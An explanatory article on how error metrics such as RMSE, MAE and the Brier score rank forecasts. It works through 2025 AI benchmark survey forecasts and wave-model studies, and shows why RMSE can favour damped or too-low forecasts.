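# How error metrics affect the choice between forecasts of AI capability and risk

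## How is a forecast about AI scored, and what is RMSE made of?

An error metric is a formula that compares a set of forecasts with the actual outcomes and produces a single number for how far off the forecasts were. People who forecast artificial intelligence use such metrics to compare predictions of benchmark scores (a benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for AI models), of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and of the chance of serious harm. Root mean squared error (RMSE), a very common metric for numerical forecasts, combines several kinds of error, and a metric that weights them differently can rank the same forecasts in a different order. People who choose a metric are therefore also deciding, often without noticing, which kinds of error count most.

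Much of the theory comes from weather, climate and river forecasting, where forecasters can check large numbers of forecasts against measurements. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, an online guide to scoring methods written by meteorologists, notes that the methods carry over easily to other fields. The algebra does carry over, since it holds for any list of paired numbers. But applying findings about how river flow forecasts behave in practice to forecasts about AI is an inference.

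Forecasters and evaluators of AI produce three kinds of number that need scoring. A point forecast is a single value for a quantity that will later be known, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year. A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen. The third kind is an estimate of a model's true score, which is the success rate it would show over an unlimited supply of questions similar to those in a test. A laboratory gets this estimate by running the model on a few hundred test questions. Nobody ever observes the true score, so nobody can calculate the estimate's error by subtracting one from the other.

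### A year of forecasts and outcomes

The 2025 AI Digest survey collected a small set of point and probability forecasts, and most of the outcomes are now known. AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, ran the survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. All questions were optional, so a somewhat different group answered each one. Epoch AI, a research institute that analysed the results, counts 378 respondents on one benchmark and 345 on another.

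The respondents came mainly through AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter. Of these, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of that group had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 there would be machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, above 10%. The forecasts scored are therefore those of a fairly junior and worried group close to the AI safety community, and their errors may not resemble those of economists or of AI researchers at large.

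Five questions asked for the best score that any AI system would reach on a named benchmark by 31 December 2025. Four of the benchmarks give percentages:

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real GitHub issues.
- Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- OSWorld has a few hundred everyday computer tasks.
- FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems.

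The fifth, RE-Bench, is scored on a scale where 1 is the score of a strong human reference solution. Its error (a forecast of 1.1 against an outcome of 1.13) cannot be averaged with errors measured in percentage points, and neither can the errors on the survey's items about company revenue and public concern.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines the group's forecast as the median of the individual forecasters' medians. This combines hundreds of people's forecasts into one per benchmark, which gives four errors in total. Each error in the table is the forecast minus the outcome, so a negative error is an underestimate. The last two columns are calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

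| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Error (points) | Share of total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 | 8% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20.0 | 66% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 | 26% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 | 0.1% |

The Cybench miss has a few likely causes. Based on the few dozen written rationales, Epoch AI suggests that many respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend, and that many expected laboratories to keep quiet about high scores on a hacking test. The organisers also gave respondents too low a starting point. The survey materials put the Cybench record at 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later found that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 model at 45%.

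The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, partly by luck. Midway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high after it. The pooled median fell between the two, close to the actual score.

### From four errors to one number

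The simplest summary of the four errors is their average, the bias. Here it is −6.55 points, so the median forecast was too low on average. Because bias keeps the sign of each error, errors of opposite sign cancel. A forecaster who is 20 points too high on one benchmark and 20 points too low on another has a bias of zero across the two.

Mean absolute error (MAE) drops the signs before averaging, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. For the survey, it is 10.1 points. Mean squared error (MSE) removes the signs by squaring each error before averaging, which gives 152.4 squared percentage points. RMSE is the square root of MSE, 12.3 points. Taking the root restores the forecast's units. It never changes which of two models ranks higher, as Hodson (2022) points out in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*.

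Squaring changes the ranking because it changes how much each miss counts. EUMeTrain's *Mean Absolute Error (MAE) and Root Mean Squared Error (RMSE)* explains that MAE gives every point of error the same weight. When errors are squared, a miss of 20 points counts four times as much as a miss of 10. Cybench makes up half of the survey's total absolute error but two thirds of its total squared error. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (2017), a conference abstract on ocean forecasts, gives the identity that RMSE² equals MAE² plus the variance of the absolute errors. For the survey, that is 152.4 = 102.0 + 50.4. If all four misses had been the same size, the variance would be zero and RMSE would equal MAE.

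Statisticians have disagreed for about two centuries over whether to use RMSE or MAE. Hodson argues that neither is better in itself. If errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the model with the lowest RMSE is also the most likely to have produced the data. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values, the same holds for MAE. The argument is sound, but using it requires some idea of how the errors are distributed, and four errors are far too few to tell a bell curve from a Laplace curve.

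Scatter is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how much they vary around the bias. Correlation, written ρ, ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely forecasts and outcomes follow a straight line. Some large errors do not affect it. For example, subtracting 30 points from every forecast, or halving every forecast, leaves ρ unchanged.

Probability forecasts need their own scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. The survey's median respondent gave a 60% probability to OpenAI reporting a raised cybersecurity risk level by the end of 2025. OpenAI did report one, so the Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the log score, with natural logarithms, is −ln(0.6)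 ≈ 0.51.

### Splitting RMSE into bias and scatter

The bias and the scatter together fix the RMSE. Write e for the error in one case and b for the bias, the average of all the e's. Each error then has two parts, the bias and the remainder:

e = b + (e − b)

Squaring both sides gives

e² = b² + 2b(e − b) + (e − b)²

Now average over all cases. The left side becomes the MSE. The first term on the right is the same number in every case and stays b². In the middle term 2b is a constant, and the remainders (e − b) average to zero, because deviations from an average always do. The last term averages to the variance of the errors, which is the scatter squared. What remains is

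MSE = bias² + scatter²

The survey's MSE of 152.4 is the sum of its squared bias (42.9) and its squared scatter (109.5, from a scatter of 10.5 points). The bias therefore accounts for 28% of the MSE, and the other 72% comes from differences in error between benchmarks. Adding 6.55 points to every forecast would have removed the bias but only lowered the RMSE from 12.3 to 10.5.

The identity also shows that forecasters can have the same RMSE but make different kinds of error. Suppose one forecaster is 10 points too low on every benchmark, and another is 10 points too high on half of them and 10 too low on the rest. Both have an RMSE of 10 (and an MAE of 10). The first forecaster's error is all bias, so a reader who knew the record could correct it by adding 10 points to each forecast. The second forecaster has no bias, so adding a constant to every forecast would not help.

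The identity holds exactly only if the scatter is calculated by dividing by the number of cases, N. Many statistics programs divide by N − 1 when they compute a standard deviation. With only four cases, that raises the scatter from 10.5 to 12.1, and the two parts no longer add up to the MSE.

### Splitting the scatter again

Scatter has an inner structure too. Each error is a forecast f minus an outcome o, and the bias is the average forecast minus the average outcome. The remainder is therefore the difference between two deviations:

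e − b = (f − average f) − (o − average o)

Square this and average over the cases. The first deviation gives σf², the variance of the forecasts, and the second gives σo², the variance of the outcomes. The cross term is minus twice the average product of the two deviations. That average product is the covariance, which equals ρσfσo by the definition of correlation. So

scatter² = σf² + σo² − 2ρσfσo

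Taylor (2000), in *Summarizing Multiple Aspects of Model Performance in a Single Diagram*, set out both identities for climate models and noticed that the second has the form of the law of cosines. If two sides of a triangle have lengths σf and σo, and the angle between them has cosine ρ, then the length of the third side is the scatter. Taylor used this geometry to plot dozens of models as points on one chart, so that readers can see whether a model's swings have the wrong size or the wrong pattern.

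The standard deviation is 17.1 points for the survey's four forecasts and 16.8 for the outcomes. Their correlation is 0.81, so the angle between these two sides of Taylor's triangle is about 36 degrees. By the law of cosines, the square of the third side is 290.8 + 281.1 − 462.4 = 109.5, as expected.

A small rearrangement makes these numbers easier to read:

scatter² = (σf − σo)² + 2σfσo(1 − ρ)

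The first term measures a mismatch in spread and is 0.1 for the survey. The second measures a mismatch in pattern and is 109.4. The forecasters predicted the overall spread between easy and hard benchmarks almost exactly, so nearly all the error in these two terms came from the pattern. For example, they predicted that the score on SWE-bench Verified would be 26 points higher than on Cybench, but at the end of the year the Cybench score was one point higher.

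σf appears twice in the unrearranged formula, with opposite signs, so a forecaster can sometimes lower the scatter, and therefore the RMSE, by making the forecasts vary less around the same average. RMSE can therefore reward forecasts that vary too little, whatever their average. Scaling positive forecasts down by a common factor reduces both their spread and their average, and in that case RMSE can favour forecasts that are too low.

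Hodson, Over and Foks (2021) argue in *Mean squared error, deconstructed* that such components should be reported routinely. They object to composite scores, which add up several metrics using chosen weights, because the total has no clear meaning even if each metric has one. The components of the MSE add up to it by algebra, so they need no chosen weights. They tried the approach on three streamflow models at 1,021 river gauges in the United States, where they could also split the error by season. A four-row table is too small for such a detailed breakdown.

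### Another decomposition with the same name

Statisticians use the words "bias-variance decomposition" for a formula that looks almost identical and answers a different question. It concerns one fixed target and many imagined repetitions of the attempt to measure it. Let θ be the true value, say a model's true success rate, and let θ̂ be the estimate that an evaluator gets from a sample of test questions. Another sample would have given another θ̂. Write E for the average over all the samples that the evaluator might have drawn. *Bias, variance, and estimators*, a textbook chapter, derives the result by adding and subtracting E[θ̂] inside the square:

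E[(θ̂ − θ)²] = E[(θ̂ − E[θ̂])²] + (E[θ̂] − θ)² = variance + bias²

The cross term drops out for the same reason as before, since deviations from an average themselves average to zero.

Suppose a model would solve 70% of all tasks of one kind. An evaluator tests it on 100 of them, drawn at random, with a faulty grader that rejects some correct answers, so the expected score is 67%. The bias is −3 points. Random sampling adds a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. The MSE is the squared bias plus the variance, 9 + 22.1 = 31.1, and the RMSE is about 5.6 points. With 400 tasks, the variance would fall to 5.5, but the bias would still be −3 points.

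Machine-learning courses usually teach a version of this for prediction. In EPFL's course notes, the training set varies, and a further term covers noise in the outcome itself, which no method can remove.

The survey calculation includes no such repetitions. The scatter of 10.5 points measures how much the error varies between benchmarks, with the forecasts held fixed. The statistical variance of the median forecast would measure how much that median would move if AI Digest polled another few hundred similar people. With several hundred answers per question, this variance may well be small, and recruiting more respondents would reduce it further. More respondents would not reduce the scatter across benchmarks in the same way, because the errors of people who share a mistaken view of Cybench do not cancel out.

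The statistical version applies to the survey in one respect, because the outcomes are themselves estimates. The Cybench result of 82% comes from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. According to Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who took part in the survey and finished third, Anthropic reimplemented only 39 of the 40 tasks, and the model solved 32 of them. On the full set it would have scored 80% or 82.5%, depending on the missing task. For OSWorld, Epoch AI first recorded an outcome of 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. That revision alone changes the survey's bias from −5.0 to −6.6 points and its RMSE from 11.1 to 12.3. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's own evaluation of o3 gave about 25%, while the highest figure from Epoch AI's evaluations was closer to 18.7%.

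Forecasters mostly ignore errors in the observations, which JWGFVR considers tolerable when those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts. This holds for the Cybench forecast, which missed by 20 points when the observed score was uncertain by only 2 or 3. It does not hold for the FrontierMath forecast, whose error of 0.7 points means little because two organisations' scores for the same model can differ by 6 points.

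### How little four cases establish

A bias of −6.55 points is weak evidence that this group underestimates progress on benchmarks. The usual calculation for small samples gives the average a standard error of 6.0 points and a 95% interval from about −26 to +13, so the data are consistent with a group whose forecasts run far too low or well too high. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the four errors as independent. The same people made the forecasts in the same weeks, and the same few laboratories produced the outcomes.

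Leaving out a single benchmark can change these statistics substantially. Without Cybench, the bias shrinks to −2.1 points, the RMSE falls to 8.4 and the correlation rises to 0.91. Without FrontierMath, the correlation drops from 0.81 to 0.46, because much of it comes from that benchmark's low forecast and low outcome. A correlation based on four points is almost useless as a measure of forecasting ability.

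Evidence from outside the table does not settle the direction of the bias either. *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. This adds little new evidence, because the survey also overestimated progress on that benchmark and people in the same circle made both forecasts. Cotra individually overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, while the group's median was too low on three of the four.

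The Cybench miss looks less dramatic when we consider the ranges that some respondents gave. Respondents could add an interval that they believed had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and 130 gave a valid one for Cybench. The median forecast was 20 points below the actual score of 82%, but Epoch AI found that 70% of the intervals included that score, compared with the 80% respondents were aiming for.

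## Why can RMSE favour a forecast that is too low?

If forecasts are right on average, multiplying them all by the same number below 1 adds bias by making them too low on average. It also usually reduces scatter, because the forecasts vary less. If the squared scatter falls by more than the squared bias rises, RMSE improves, and the lowered forecasts rank above the originals.

Mentaschi, Besio and colleagues (2013) described this effect in *Problems in RMSE-based wave model validations*. They encountered it while looking for the best settings of WAVEWATCH III, a computer model of ocean waves, for storms in the Mediterranean. Their conference slides, *Improving wave model validation based on RMSE*, report that fitting the model by RMSE led to settings with a strong negative bias.

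### An artificial example

To isolate the effect, Mentaschi and colleagues made up a series of outcomes and two forecasts. The outcomes follow 1 + sin t over half a cycle, in 120 steps, so they rise smoothly from 1 to 2 and fall back to 1. The first forecast alternates between 0.7 above the outcome and 0.7 below it. These errors cancel, so it has no bias. The second is the first forecast multiplied by 0.87, which makes it 13% too low on average. Both forecasts have a correlation of 0.407 with the outcomes, because scaling a forecast doesn't change its correlation.

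Normalised RMSE, which here means RMSE divided by the root mean square of the outcomes, is 0.421 for the unbiased forecast and 0.389 for the one that is too low. Plain RMSE gives the same ranking because both figures have the same divisor. According to the formulas for the two series, the 13% cut raises the squared bias from 0 to 0.045 but lowers the squared scatter from 0.490 to 0.372.

Mentaschi and colleagues consider the unbiased forecast clearly the better of the two, but it is still poor. Its standard deviation is about two and a half times that of the outcomes, and a constant forecast equal to the average outcome would have a normalised RMSE below 0.2, far lower than either forecast's. The example proves that an underestimate can have a lower RMSE than an unbiased forecast, but it exaggerates how much underestimating would improve the RMSE of a reasonable forecast.

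### Why a small cut lowers RMSE

Suppose an unbiased forecast has mean m, and a forecaster cuts every value by a small fraction d. The bias is then −dm, and its square is d²m². The squared scatter falls by

2dσf(σf − ρσo) − d²σf²

When the cut d is small, d² is much smaller than d. A 1% cut adds only one ten-thousandth of m² to the squared bias, while the main term in the scatter shrinks in proportion to the cut. So as long as σf is larger than ρσo, a small enough cut always lowers RMSE.

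Cutting the forecast further improves RMSE by less and less. In the artificial series, a cut of 1% removes 0.0097 from the squared scatter and adds 0.0003 to the squared bias. RMSE is lowest at a cut of about 15%. Beyond that, further cuts increase the squared bias by more than they reduce the squared scatter, and at 30% RMSE is the same as with no cut.

The scatter falls because the correlation is imperfect. The part of the squared scatter that measures a mismatch in pattern, 2σfσo(1 − ρ), is proportional to σf, so it shrinks when the forecasts vary less. If forecasts and outcomes have the same standard deviation, a small cut reduces this term by more than the resulting mismatch in spread adds. If the correlation were perfect, this term would already be zero and the cut would not reduce the scatter.

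### The test on real waves

The test on real waves compared 43 settings of the model in 17 storms, using measurements from 23 buoys off Italy and Spain. It covered the significant wave height (roughly the average height of the highest third of the waves) and the mean period (the average time between waves). Three of the settings, ACC350, BJA and TC, are published sets of equations for how waves gain and lose energy. Their results are based on 29,620 observations.

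| Quantity | Setting | Bias | ρ | Normalised RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave height | ACC350 | +2.1% | 0.883 | 0.2864 |
| Wave height | BJA | −4.6% | 0.885 | 0.2800 |
| Wave height | TC | −11.9% | 0.889 | 0.2798 |
| Mean period | ACC350 | +1.5% | 0.640 | 0.2424 |
| Mean period | BJA | +1.0% | 0.639 | 0.2485 |
| Mean period | TC | −8.4% | 0.659 | 0.2395 |

TC underestimated both quantities the most but had the lowest normalised RMSE on both. Mentaschi and colleagues had expected ACC350 to score better, because it had much less bias than TC and roughly the same correlation.

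The small difference in correlation between TC and ACC350 matters. When the standard deviations are equal, squared scatter is proportional to 1 − ρ, so raising ρ from ACC350's 0.883 to TC's 0.889 lowers 1 − ρ by 5% and the scatter by about 2.6%. TC's normalised RMSE for wave height is only 2.3% lower than ACC350's, so its slightly better correlation could account for the whole gap. The slides swap the two correlations, giving 0.889 for ACC350. If the slides are right, TC had the lower RMSE despite a lower correlation, and the case against RMSE is stronger. In both versions, TC had the lower RMSE despite an underestimate of 12%.

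BJA gives a clearer comparison for wave height. Its correlation is only 0.002 higher than ACC350's, equivalent to less than 1% of the scatter, yet its normalised RMSE is 2.2% lower and it underestimates the waves by 4.6%. But the settings differ in more than scale. For mean period, ACC350 and BJA have nearly the same bias and correlation, yet their normalised RMSE differs by 2.5%. The remaining difference must come from how much their forecasts vary.

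The pattern across all 43 settings is better evidence than any single pair. The correlation stayed roughly constant, and settings with a lower average also tended to have less scatter. The points lie close to a line that Mentaschi and colleagues derived for small biases, on which a forecast 10% too low has about 5% less scatter. *Why NRMSE is not completly reliable for forecast/hindcast model test performances*, an abstract from the same year, describes the dependence between bias and scatter as almost linear. The 43 settings are versions of one model tested on the same storms, so they are not 43 independent tests.

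*A two-way coupled high resolution wave hindcast for the South China Sea* (2024), another wave study, repeats the advice not to rely on normalised RMSE and uses the HH index, which Mentaschi and colleagues recommend instead.

### The best scaling factor

The general result needs only a little algebra. Let f be a forecast, o its outcome and E the average over all cases. If a forecaster multiplies every forecast by α, then

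MSE(α) = E[(αf − o)²] = α²E[f²] − 2αE[fo] + E[o²]

This is a parabola in α that opens upwards. Its slope is 2αE[f²] − 2E[fo], which is zero at

α* = E[fo] / E[f²]

If f is unbiased, forecasts and outcomes have the same mean m. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so E[fo] = m² + ρσfσo. In the same way, E[f²] = m² + σf². The best factor is therefore

α* = (m² + ρσfσo) / (m² + σf²)

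The best factor is below 1 exactly when σf is larger than ρσo, so RMSE then favours scaling the forecast down. If σf is smaller than ρσo, RMSE favours scaling up, and with a positive mean the forecast with the lowest RMSE is too high on average. If the two are equal, the best factor is 1. Mentaschi and colleagues do not state the condition that σf must be larger than ρσo when they first claim that RMSE is lowest at a negative bias. It follows from their later assumption that unbiased forecasts and outcomes have similar standard deviations. If the standard deviations are equal and the correlation is below 1, σf is always larger than ρσo.

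ρσo/σf is the slope of the best-fitting straight line that predicts outcomes from forecasts. A slope below 1 means that when two forecasts are 10 points apart, their outcomes are on average less than 10 points apart. High forecasts therefore tend to be too high and low ones too low.

A forecaster who always reports the average outcome expected from what is known does not exaggerate in this way, so the slope and the best factor are both 1. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) notes that this conditional average also has the lowest expected squared error. Scaling forecasts down lowers RMSE only if they vary more than this average does.

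Because the parabola is symmetric about α*, every factor between 2α* − 1 and 1 gives a lower RMSE than the unbiased forecast. With a best factor of 0.85, as in the artificial series, any cut of less than 30% lowers RMSE.

The same result holds when estimating a single fixed number. The target does not vary, so σo is zero and the condition becomes σf > 0, which any noisy estimate meets. *Linear shrinkage of sample covariance matrix or matrices under elliptical distributions* (Ollila, 2023) proves that multiplying any unbiased estimator by a suitable factor below 1 lowers its MSE. The best factor is 1/(1 + R), where R is the estimator's MSE divided by the square of the true value. For example, the usual estimate of a variance divides a sum of squares by n − 1 so that it is right on average. For normally distributed data, dividing by n + 1 instead lowers the MSE but makes the estimate too low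 on average.

An estimate that is already too low can need scaling up instead of down. Dobriban and Sheng (2019), in *WONDER*, show that for a positive true value, the best factor is above 1 only if the estimate is biased downwards and its MSE is smaller than the size of the bias times the true value. They studied ridge regression, which deliberately pulls its estimates towards zero, and found that the weights in a weighted combination of such estimates should add up to more than 1. Lowering a forecast therefore improves its RMSE only up to a point.

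### What the argument assumes

The main assumption is that the forecaster can multiply the forecasts but cannot also add a constant. Mentaschi and colleagues are wrong that a constant correlation by itself forces the mean and the standard deviation to rise and fall together, because subtracting 10 points from every forecast lowers the mean without changing the standard deviation or the correlation. If the forecast was unbiased, this subtraction adds 100 to the MSE without reducing any other part of the error. So when forecasts differ only by a constant, RMSE favours the unbiased one.

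If the forecaster can multiply the forecasts by a factor and also add a constant, the lowest RMSE comes from pulling them towards the average outcome instead of towards zero. *Kling-Gupta linear regression* (2026) describes this for ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line by squared error, where the fitted values have the right mean but vary less than the outcomes. RMSE then still favours a damped forecast, but an unbiased one. In the artificial series, this correction would reduce the normalised RMSE to about 0.17, compared with 0.389 for the forecast that was only cut by 13%.

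The mean also has to be positive, because scaling a forecast down moves it towards zero, which lowers it only if it is positive. For a quantity that is negative on average, such as the yearly profit of a company that usually loses money, the same algebra favours forecasts that are too high. For a quantity with a mean of zero, scaling changes the spread but creates no bias.

Two forecasts have the same correlation with the outcomes if one is an exact multiple of the other. Forecasts by different people or from different models are rarely exact multiples, and their correlations differ. RMSE still tends to favour the forecast that is too low, but a difference in correlation can outweigh this tendency. The TC result shows that a difference of less than 0.01 in correlation can affect the ranking as much as the tendency does.

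### Which forecasts about AI fit

Mentaschi and colleagues tested wave models, so applying their result to AI forecasts is an inference from the algebra. The result should apply best to forecasts that multiply a baseline by a growth factor, because changing the growth factor scales every forecast by the same proportion.

Revenue forecasts are often of this kind. Many respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey seem to have extrapolated growth of "2-3× per year", according to Epoch AI. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8 times, from around $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. Revenue also differs widely between companies. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's about $0.9 billion. A forecaster who chose a single growth factor for a list of such companies by minimising RMSE on past years would face much the same problem as the wave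 modellers.

RMSE can also favour forecasts of AI incident counts that are too low. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and near misses involving AI, listed 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. A simple forecasting method would multiply last year's count in each category by the same factor. In an invented example, three categories had 10, 20 and 90 incidents last year and have 25, 40 and 115 this year. The total has grown from 120 to 180, so a factor of 1.5 gives forecasts with no bias and an RMSE of 14.1. The factor that minimises RMSE, about 1.33, reduces it to 10.6 but predicts a total of 159, which is 12% too low.

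RMSE favours the low factor here because the largest category grew more slowly than the other two. With a factor of 1.5, the forecast for that category is 20 too high, and this error contributes the most to the RMSE once the errors are squared. If the largest category had grown fastest, the factor with the lowest RMSE would have been above 1.5.

Incomplete incident counts can also favour forecasts that are too low, which can look like the effect of RMSE. Atherton (2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, some of them recent and some found by working through older reporting. If people add incidents from 2025 long after that year ends, a count made early in 2026 is too small, and low forecasts scored against it look better than they should under any metric.

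The effect also requires more than one forecast. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) concerns a single number, the count for healthcare and biotechnology between February and May 2026. With one forecast and one outcome, there is no scatter to reduce, so RMSE is the size of the miss and an underestimate has no advantage. The same is true of the survey's question on combined revenue, where the median forecast of $16 billion was about half the outcome and a lower forecast would have increased the RMSE.

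A common scaling factor fits benchmark scores less well because they stop at 100%. Multiplying a forecast of 88% by 1.2 gives an impossible score. Forecasters who expect progress a few months sooner may raise a forecast of 40% by a lot and one of 88% by very little, so no single factor describes both changes. According to Epoch AI, some SWE-bench Verified forecasters reasoned from the level near 90% where they expected scores to flatten out, rather than from a growth factor.

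Scaling does not make sense for forecasts of dates, because calendar years have no natural zero. Reducing the year 2030 by 3% gives 1969. A forecaster who expects an event sooner subtracts years, and for that kind of change RMSE favours zero bias. A forecast of the number of years until an event does have a natural zero, so it can at least be scaled.

### How large is the effect?

When forecasts and outcomes have the same standard deviation σ, the formula for the best factor simplifies. The best cut is

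1 − α* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + (m/σ)²)

The cut is larger when the correlation is low and smaller when the mean is large relative to the standard deviation. This agrees with the slides, where Mentaschi and colleagues say the effect is clearest when forecasters tune a parameter that amplifies the results, the correlation is below 0.9, and the standard deviation is about as large as the mean.

Two invented examples show how much this effect can vary. One resembles a set of benchmark scores in percent, and the other resembles a quantity that varies widely, such as the number of incidents per category. In both, the forecasts are unbiased before scaling.

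| | Benchmark scores | Spread-out quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 30 |
| Standard deviation of forecasts and outcomes | 20 | 30 |
| Correlation | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Best factor α* | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| RMSE of the unbiased forecast | 15.5 | 26.8 |
| RMSE at the best factor | 15.4 | 25.5 |
| Bias at the best factor | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| Factor at which the gain is used up | 0.94 | 0.60 |

For the benchmark scores, the effect is too small to worry about, since the best factor lowers RMSE by less than 1% and makes the forecasts 1.8 points too low. For the spread-out quantity, the forecast with the lowest RMSE is 20% too low on average, and one that is almost 40% too low still has a lower RMSE than the unbiased forecast. The best factor lowers RMSE by only about 5%, so someone who picks the forecast with the lowest RMSE can accept a large bias for a small improvement.

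The 2025 benchmark forecasts allow a rough check. For the survey's median forecasts, σf is 17.1 points and ρσo is 13.6. These forecasts were too low on average, so the algebra for an unbiased forecast applies only after multiplying them all by 1.105 to remove the bias. Multiplying the corrected forecasts by a further 0.98 minimises RMSE.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus answered the same questions in its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. The survey's forecasts were 90.2% for SWE-bench Verified, 73.9% for Cybench, 72% for OSWorld and 59.8% for FrontierMath. Their correlation with the outcomes is also 0.81, but their standard deviation is only 10.8 points, which is less than ρσo (13.5 points). These forecasts were too high on average. Multiplying them by 0.933 removes that bias, and multiplying the results by a further 1.01 gives the lowest RMSE, so RMSE favours a slight overestimate.

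This last step changes RMSE by less than a tenth of a point in both groups, and four benchmarks are too few to show whether either group would usually meet the condition. But the two sets of forecasts have the same correlation and the same outcomes, and RMSE favours moving them in opposite directions because one group's forecasts vary more than the other's.

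## Is RMSE's preference for damped forecasts a fault, and do corrected indices repair it?

RMSE's preference for damped forecasts is appropriate if the user wants each forecast to be the average of the outcomes that could follow it. It is a fault if the user needs forecasts that vary as much as reality does, or that include its extremes. Researchers have proposed other scores to correct it, including the HH index and the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE). Both can reverse a ranking based on RMSE, but each has faults of its own.

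### Why damping can be right

Suppose a forecaster has to state a single number x for an uncertain outcome Y. The expected squared error is

E[(x − Y)²] = (x − E[Y])² + variance of Y

The forecaster cannot change the variance of Y, so the best choice is x = E[Y], the mean of Y given everything the forecaster knows. Gneiting (2009) shows in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that only the Bregman functions, a family of scores whose best-known member is squared error, reward the mean in this way. He argues that whoever requests a forecast should either announce the score in advance or say which summary they want, such as the mean or the median. *Kling-Gupta linear regression* points out that scores that all reward the mean can still rank imperfect forecasts differently, so the choice of score matters even when the requested summary is the mean.

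A forecast can be right on average and still be a poor estimate of this conditional mean. In the invented benchmark example, forecasts and outcomes both have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, and their correlation is 0.7. If the relationship is linear, outcomes average only 81 when the forecast is 90, because 60 + 0.7 × 30 = 81. A forecaster whose users want the mean should therefore have said 81. Correcting every forecast in this way moves it 30% of the way towards 60, which lowers the RMSE from 15.5 to 14.3 and adds no bias.

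Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, derive the general result for models of river flow. If the forecaster can remove the bias by adding a constant, the only part of the MSE that still depends on the spread of the forecasts is σf² − 2ρσfσo. This is lowest at σf = ρσo. They also restate an earlier formula by the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

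1 − MSE/σo² = ρ² − (ρ − σf/σo)² − (bias/σo)²

The left side is a skill score that measures improvement over always forecasting the average outcome. Hydrologists call it the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE). For a given correlation ρ, its maximum is ρ², reached when the forecast has zero bias and a spread of ρσo. An unbiased forecast that varies as much as the outcomes scores only 2ρ − 1. In the benchmark example that is 0.40, compared with 0.49 for the damped forecast. When the correlation is below 0.5, such a forecast scores worse than always forecasting the average.

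In practice, a forecaster must estimate ρ from a track record, and for AI that record is short. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, leaving out one benchmark can change ρ substantially, so nobody can tell whether the next set of forecasts needs a little damping or a lot.

The survey also reported medians, whereas the mean is the forecast that minimises expected squared error. A score close to its ceiling of 100% can fall much further below the median than it can rise above it. The mean is then below the median, so RMSE favours a lower number than the one the survey reported.

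### What the conditional mean leaves out

The mean can be a value that almost never occurs. Suppose a laboratory is equally likely to release a new model by December, raising the best score on a benchmark to 80%, or to delay it, leaving the score at 50%. A forecast of 65% has an expected squared error of 225, compared with 450 for a forecast of either 50% or 80%. But the score will not be 65%, and someone preparing for December needs to know about both possibilities.

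Damping also removes extremes. Gupta and colleagues distinguish the average outcome after a given forecast from the average forecast before a given outcome. At the spread that minimises MSE, a straight line predicting outcomes from forecasts has a slope of 1, so the forecasts are right on average. A line predicting forecasts from outcomes has a slope of only ρ², so forecasts are too low when outcomes are very high. For a model of Austria's Pitten River that they tuned by NSE, they report slopes of 0.96 and 0.77, respectively. Its forecasts would be about right on average, but too low on the days of the largest floods.

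Scoring the forecasts only on flood days would create a worse problem. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) explains that if evaluators keep only the cases where the outcome exceeded a threshold, the best forecast is the average of the outcomes above that threshold. Forecasters would then score best by always predicting an extreme, however unlikely. Similarly, someone who looks back only at the AI benchmarks where progress was fastest will find that almost any forecaster was too cautious. A user who cares about extremes can instead ask for the probability of crossing a threshold, or for a high quantile, a value the outcome should rarely exceed.

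### Weather models trained on squared error

Machine-learning weather models show the effect of minimising squared error on a large scale. DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, outputs about 86 million numbers for each six-hour step. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) report in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* that such models match or beat the best physics-based forecasts overall, but that those producing a single forecast draw weather maps that are too smooth, with storms that are too weak.

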